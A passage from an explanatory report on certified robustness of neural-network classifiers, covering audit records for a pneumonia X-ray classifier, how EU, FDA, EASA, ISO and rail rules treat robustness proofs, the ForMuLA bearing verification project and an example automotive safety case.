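The headline figure of 78.5% is correct, since 1,570 of the 2,000 cases are in the top row, but only 68% of sick patients have this protection. The record should also state how many mistakes were certified. If 21 of the 54 missed pneumonia cases have a certificate for "normal", the hospital knows that it should not skip a second reading just because a result is certified.

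Abstentions need their own row because a vendor can improve other figures by making the classifier abstain more often. Accuracy is 92.9% over all patients but 95.1% among those who got an answer. Results for smaller groups belong in the record even when they are imprecise. If 18 of 40 children with pneumonia have a correct, certified result, the share is 45%, but the true share could plausibly be between 29% and 62%. The hospital might then decide not to use the classifier for children until the vendor has tested it on more of them.

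To check the record, the auditor compares the hashes with the installed files and confirms that the 0.5 refers to the stated brightness scale. The entry for the input shows that the certificate doesn't cover changes to the raw scan. The auditor then picks 200 of the test images and repeats the votes with fresh random noise, preferably using a certifier that someone else wrote. At the speed Cohen and colleagues reported, this takes less than 40 minutes on one graphics card. A few images near the limit will gain or lose their certificates by chance, but chance doesn't explain a drop from 157 certified by the vendor to 120 certified by the auditor.

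The auditor should also attack some certified images. A smoothing certificate covers the majority vote, so to refute one, the auditor has to show that the vote changes on an altered image within the radius. A single wrong answer from the underlying network is not enough. With a 0.1% error allowance, up to two false certificates among the 2,000 images would not be surprising, but ten would indicate a fault.

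The record also has to state which changes make it out of date:

| Change | What the vendor has to redo |
|---|---|
| New weights, including a new seed or 8-bit rounding | All certificates and test results |
| New cropping, contrast adjustment, noise level or number of votes | All certificates and test results |
| New processor or software library | A sample first, then everything if the results differ by more than chance allows |
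| A fault discovered in the certifier | All certificates, on the same test images |
| New scanner or a different mix of patients | Test results, on new cases |

In the last case, the certificates for the old images remain true because the classifier has not changed. But the 68% and 83% figures come from a patient population the hospital may no longer see. Between audits, the hospital can check for such a shift by tracking how often the classifier abstains, which doesn't require confirmed diagnoses. If the abstention rate rises from 2.3% to 6% after a new scanner arrives, the vendor should collect new test cases before the next scheduled audit.

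## How do regulators and safety standards treat such guarantees?

Even if an auditor confirms that a certificate is sound, a regulator might not accept it as evidence. European and American authorities now cover the robustness of AI systems in laws, guidance and standards, but none of the texts below makes a robustness certificate a condition of approval. Aviation guidance comes closest, because it includes formal methods, which prove properties mathematically, as possible evidence.

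### Medical devices

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since August 2024, sets duties for high-risk systems. An X-ray classifier usually counts as high-risk because it is a medical device that an independent body must assess before sale. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their life. Developers must make them as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example with backup systems, and must take measures where appropriate against attacks, including inputs designed to make a model fail.

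Article 15 of the EU AI Act gives no norm, radius or minimum accuracy, and it doesn't mention formal proof. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must state the accuracy and robustness for which the developer has tested the system. The developer could report certified robust accuracy or accuracy under a few known attacks, which may be far higher than the true worst-case accuracy.

These duties don't apply to medical devices yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, including medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). For uses that the Act lists individually, such as software that selects job applicants, it postponed them to 2 December 2027.

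Until then, manufacturers have to meet the Medical Device Regulation of 2017. It requires software to perform reliably and repeatably, and developers to follow the state of the art in risk management, verification and validation. It has no specific rule on adversarial examples. A manufacturer that lists image noise as a hazard could use a certificate to show that small amounts of noise don't change the diagnosis, but would still need measurements of how much noise real scanners produce.

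The US Food and Drug Administration's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, recommends testing on data independent of the training data, reporting results by patient group with confidence intervals, and monitoring performance after sale. Its cybersecurity section covers inputs manipulated to make a model produce wrong outputs. The recommendations do not include a formal proof of robustness.

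The FDA lets manufacturers agree with it in advance on certain changes to a device, such as retraining. A manufacturer could write a minimum certified robust accuracy into the agreed plan and release only retrained versions that meet that minimum.

### How the AI Act reaches aircraft, cars and trains

The robustness requirement in Article 15 of the EU AI Act does not apply directly to aircraft, cars or trains. The Act instead amends the safety laws for each sector, so manufacturers' robustness duties will come through future rules under those laws. When the European Commission writes detailed rules for AI safety components, it must take the high-risk requirements into account, including Article 15. The amendments are in Article 106 for railways, Articles 107 and 109 for motor vehicles, and Article 108 for aviation.

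Aviation regulators have moved furthest. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing a general framework for trustworthy AI and will then connect it to the rules for areas such as aircraft design and air traffic control. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* sets out this plan.

EASA published the first part of its proposed AI framework, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) describes it as the first of two stages, with three months for public comment. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that a second proposal will link the framework to existing aviation regulations. The framework initially limits how critical an AI system's function can be and excludes safety-related systems that keep learning in operation. An overview by EASA (2026) for a conference that September lists the first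 proposal but not the second.

### What EASA wants developers to show

The technical detail is in EASA's concept paper on machine learning. EASA describes the second issue, from March 2024, as usable but not definitive guidance, which applicants can work with until binding rules exist. On 3 June 2026, EASA released a proposed third issue for ten weeks of comments. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more automated systems.

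Several objectives in the second issue concern robustness and refer to the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which a component is meant to work.

| Objective | What the developer should show | Formal methods |
|---|---|---|
| LM-11 | Training gives stable results when the data or the random starting weights change | Not mentioned |
| LM-12 | The trained model is stable under disturbances such as sensor noise, throughout the operational design domain | Not mentioned |
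| LM-13 | The trained model is robust in adverse conditions such as snow and fog, and against adversarial inputs | Promising, but so far limited to local evaluations |
| LM-14 | The expected limits on error in new cases hold on the test data | Not mentioned |
| IMP-06 | Converting the model for the aircraft's computer has not harmed its properties | An example of the specialized methods that EASA expects to be necessary |

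EASA's closest term for what researchers call robustness to small perturbations is "stability". A certificate therefore fits objective LM-12 best, but LM-12 covers the whole operational design domain. Proofs covering whole regions of that domain exist for the ACAS Xu networks, which have only five inputs, but not for real camera images. LM-13 includes snow and fog, which usually change an image far more than any certified norm ball allows.

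For LM-13, EASA also suggests using formal tools to search for adversarial inputs and then retraining the model on them. This can improve the model but does not produce a certificate.

IMP-06 applies, for example, when developers round a 32-bit network to 8 bits. A verifier could help by proving that, for a given set of inputs, the outputs of the two versions never differ by more than a stated tolerance. LM-11 covers the differences between random seeds that Le and Cao measured.

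Aviation authorities already accept formal proof for conventional software. According to *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021), the software standard DO-178C and its supplement DO-333 made this possible in the 2010s, and they emphasize soundness. The European version of the supplement is EUROCAE's *Formal methods supplement to ED-12C and ED-109A* (2012). But a proof for conventional software checks the code against explicit requirements, which networks that read images lack.

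Ducoffe and Povéda (2024) write that aviation guidelines advocate formal methods as a means of compliance. EASA's wording is more cautious. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, notes that no regulatory guidelines yet specify the tools and methods for meeting EASA's objectives, so developers still have to choose their own.

EASA commissioned a research project, MLEAP, to help fill this gap. In the summary of its May 2024 final report, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues recommend ways to assess data, generalization and robustness, using collision avoidance, damage detection and speech recognition as examples. They warn that some theoretical measures of generalization based on the size of a network's weights are negatively correlated with how well the network generalizes. A developer who relied on such a measure for LM-14 could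 choose the worse of two networks.

### ForMuLA: proofs about a bearing

EASA has tried formal methods on a real industrial network in ForMuLA (Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance), a joint project with the equipment manufacturer Collins Aerospace, which published its report in April 2023. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, the network uses a series of sensor measurements to estimate the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in aircraft equipment. Maintenance staff use the estimate, which is a number instead of a class, on the ground.

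The Collins team describes the method in a separate paper, *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2024), which expresses the requirements for the network as mathematical properties. These include stability, which means that a small change in the measurements changes the estimated remaining life only slightly, and monotonicity, which means that measurements showing growing damage must not raise that estimate.

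These requirements apply to every possible input, which was too much for existing verifiers. Kirov and colleagues therefore replaced each requirement with many local properties, one around each case in the test data, and expressed them as linear constraints. They then combined two techniques:

1. **Abstract interpretation.** As in the interval method described earlier, the program computes a range that contains every possible output for a whole set of inputs. If the entire range is acceptable, this proves the property.
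2. **Falsification by simulation.** The program runs the network on individual inputs from the set and looks for one that violates the property.

Suppose the estimate for one bearing is 100 hours, and the property to prove is that a 5% change in the measurements must move it by at most 10 hours. If abstract interpretation gives a range of 93 to 106 hours, that proves the property. For another bearing with the same estimate, the range might be 86 to 115 hours, which is too wide for a proof. If simulation then finds an input that gives 112 hours, the property is false. If it finds no violation, the property remains neither proved nor disproved.

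EASA states that the project addressed the agency's objectives on the stability of learning algorithms (LM-11 in the table) and of trained models (LM-12). The project summary also lists robustness (LM-13) and checks of intended behaviour. The team also used statistical methods to assess data quality.

The local proofs do not show that the network is stable throughout its operational design domain, because a violation could occur between the test cases. Kirov and colleagues leave it to future work to calculate how well the local properties approximate the global ones. In its summary, EASA names scalability as the main challenge and recommends no particular tool.

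Predicting a turbofan's remaining useful life also carries little safety risk. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (2026) explains that aviation authorities let airlines rely on such health monitoring only for maintenance tasks that don't affect safety.

Kirov and Rollini (2024), in *Benchmark*, released the trained networks, test data and properties, so other researchers can repeat the analysis. The annual verifier competition uses these materials. Ladner and colleagues describe stability tests that change between 2 and 16 inputs by 5% to 40%, and monotonicity tests with shifts of 5% to 20%. A third type of property requires the estimate to lie in an expected range whenever the measurements lie in given ranges. Since some tests allow changes of 40%, the 23 counterexamples that α,β-CROWN found in 2025 may reflect harsh tests more than faulty networks.

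### The joint aviation standard and the American approach

Aircraft makers want authorities on both sides of the Atlantic to accept one standard for machine learning, as they do for conventional software. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been drafting one, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, expected the first edition in mid-2026. EASA's overview from September 2026 does not mention it.

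Aviation assigns each component an assurance level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to D, where the effect would be minor. The planned first edition covers only levels C and D, because the drafters could not agree on guidance for A and B. EASA also initially excludes machine-learning components at levels A and B.

*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) reports that the draft's verification process requires developers to show that the trained model generalizes, is stable and is robust, as evidence that training has introduced no unintended behaviour. For small networks with a few numerical inputs, Cofer proposes formal methods, other mathematical reasoning or extremely dense test data. Cofer judges that networks that process images can't yet meet these objectives.

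Formal analysis can also find faults that developers missed. Cofer reports that researchers used Marabou to examine a Boeing collision-avoidance network. They found that the network turned away from a dangerously close aircraft flying in the same direction, but did not turn away from an approaching aircraft at the minimum distance.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prefers to learn from individual applications before it writes general rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency finds the draft standard too focused on the development process and not enough on the finished model. The FAA wants applicants to measure six characteristics of that model. One is sensitivity, the change in the output when the input changes. A proven Lipschitz constant gives an upper limit on this quantity. Another, the expected error on new cases, still has to be estimated from test data.

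### Roads and railways

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which is not yet a full international standard. It supplements the standards for faults in vehicle electronics and for hazards that arise even when nothing is broken. It treats robustness as one of several properties that can matter for safety, and developers have to argue, with evidence, that the AI system meets its safety requirements.

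UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, first appeared in 2020 and reached its third edition in 2023. It requires a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, and an independent assessment of that argument. Neither ISO/PAS 8800 nor UL 4600 requires a formal robustness proof or sets a certified radius, but a developer can use such a proof where it supports a particular claim.

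Railways have no widely used equivalent for neural networks. The software standard EN 50128, which EN 50716 replaced in 2023, strongly recommended formal proof for the most critical conventional software. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) covers machine learning in aircraft, trains and cars. Bezzecchi and colleagues list it among the texts that influenced the aviation standard.

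The white paper's glossary includes GAME, a French rail principle that a new system must be at least as safe overall as existing comparable ones. A robustness certificate alone can't show this. An operator that uses a classifier instead of a driver to read signals would have to compare how often the classifier and the driver misread them, in all weather, and what happens after a misreading.

### A standard for the proofs themselves

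ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, is the international standard that deals most directly with robustness proofs. It describes how to use formal methods to assess neural networks, in any industry. The user first defines a domain, which is the set of inputs to examine, and then chooses one or more properties:

- **Stability:** the output stays the same, or within a set limit, throughout the domain. For a classifier and a norm ball, this is a robustness certificate.
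- **Sensitivity:** the output varies by no more than a stated amount as the input varies. A Lipschitz bound is one way to prove this.
- **Relevance:** the inputs that influence a decision are the ones that should, such as the sign itself and not the trees behind it.
- **Reachability:** a network acting repeatedly, for example as a controller, can or cannot lead to certain states.

The standard covers several types of method, including solvers and abstract interpretation, and explains how to use them from design to operation. It sets no minimum radius, so a network can be assessed under the standard and still be fragile. Randomized smoothing doesn't fit well into the standard's scheme because its guarantee combines a theorem with random sampling.

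Companies that sell verification tools help write such standards. According to EASA's slides on MLEAP, Numalis, one of the project's partners, edits ISO/IEC standards on AI robustness and sells software that measures robustness. Such companies know the methods well, but they also benefit when regulators ask for formal analysis.

### A certificate in a safety case

Suppose a car maker wants to show that its stop-sign classifier can withstand electrical interference in the camera. Interference can create patterns that no engineer could list in advance, so a proof covering every pattern up to a certain size is useful. The relevant part of the safety case could look like this, with invented figures:

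| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The classifier reads at least 83% of stop-sign images correctly despite interference |
| Evidence | On 1,700 of 2,000 test images free of interference, the prediction is correct and certified at ℓ2 radius 0.5 |
| Unproved assumption | Interference never changes an image by more than 0.5 in ℓ2 |

The classifier's certified robust accuracy on the test images is 85%. Allowing for the sample size lowers this to about 83%, provided the images are representative of the signs the car will encounter.

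The certificate assumes that interference from the camera stays within a certain size, which no proof about the network can establish. Suppose the certificate covers ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5. For a 224 by 224 greyscale image, that limit corresponds to a typical change of 0.57 grey levels per pixel. If engineers measure at most 0.4 grey levels on new cameras, the ℓ2 size is at most 0.35 and the certificate applies. If a damaged cable raises the interference to 0.8 grey levels, the ℓ2 size is 0.70 and the certificate no longer applies, although the classifier may still work.

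The car maker can monitor whether this assumption holds while the car is in use. Many image sensors have some pixels shielded from light, so changes in their readings reveal interference. If these changes exceed a limit, the car can warn the driver or rely on its map.

The claim is only a small part of the argument, which also needs evidence that the car finds the sign in the picture, copes with fog and brakes in time. An accuracy of 83% per image would be far too low by itself, so the argument must also cover how the car combines several images.

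In a report for the FAA, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) use a related approach for an AI system that aligns an aircraft with the runway. Their method, Overarching Properties, organizes the evidence around three questions: whether the specified behaviour is the intended one, whether the system behaves as specified, and whether anything else it does is harmless. A robustness certificate could help answer the second question if the specification requires stable outputs.

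### Approved products

No authorized medical device, vehicle or aircraft system is publicly known to rely on a robustness certificate. One of the best-documented approval efforts concerns a small Collins Aerospace network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA approved a method for showing that the network complies with the agency's rules. Collins's listed submissions include a description of the network and its operating conditions, details of the training data and process, and test results, but no formal proof.

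The network has assurance level D, the lowest of the four, and the pilot decides whether to follow its advice. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA to formally approve the first machine-learning applications by the end of 2025. Manufacturers rarely publish all the evidence they submit, so a regulator may already have received a robustness certificate in a confidential application.
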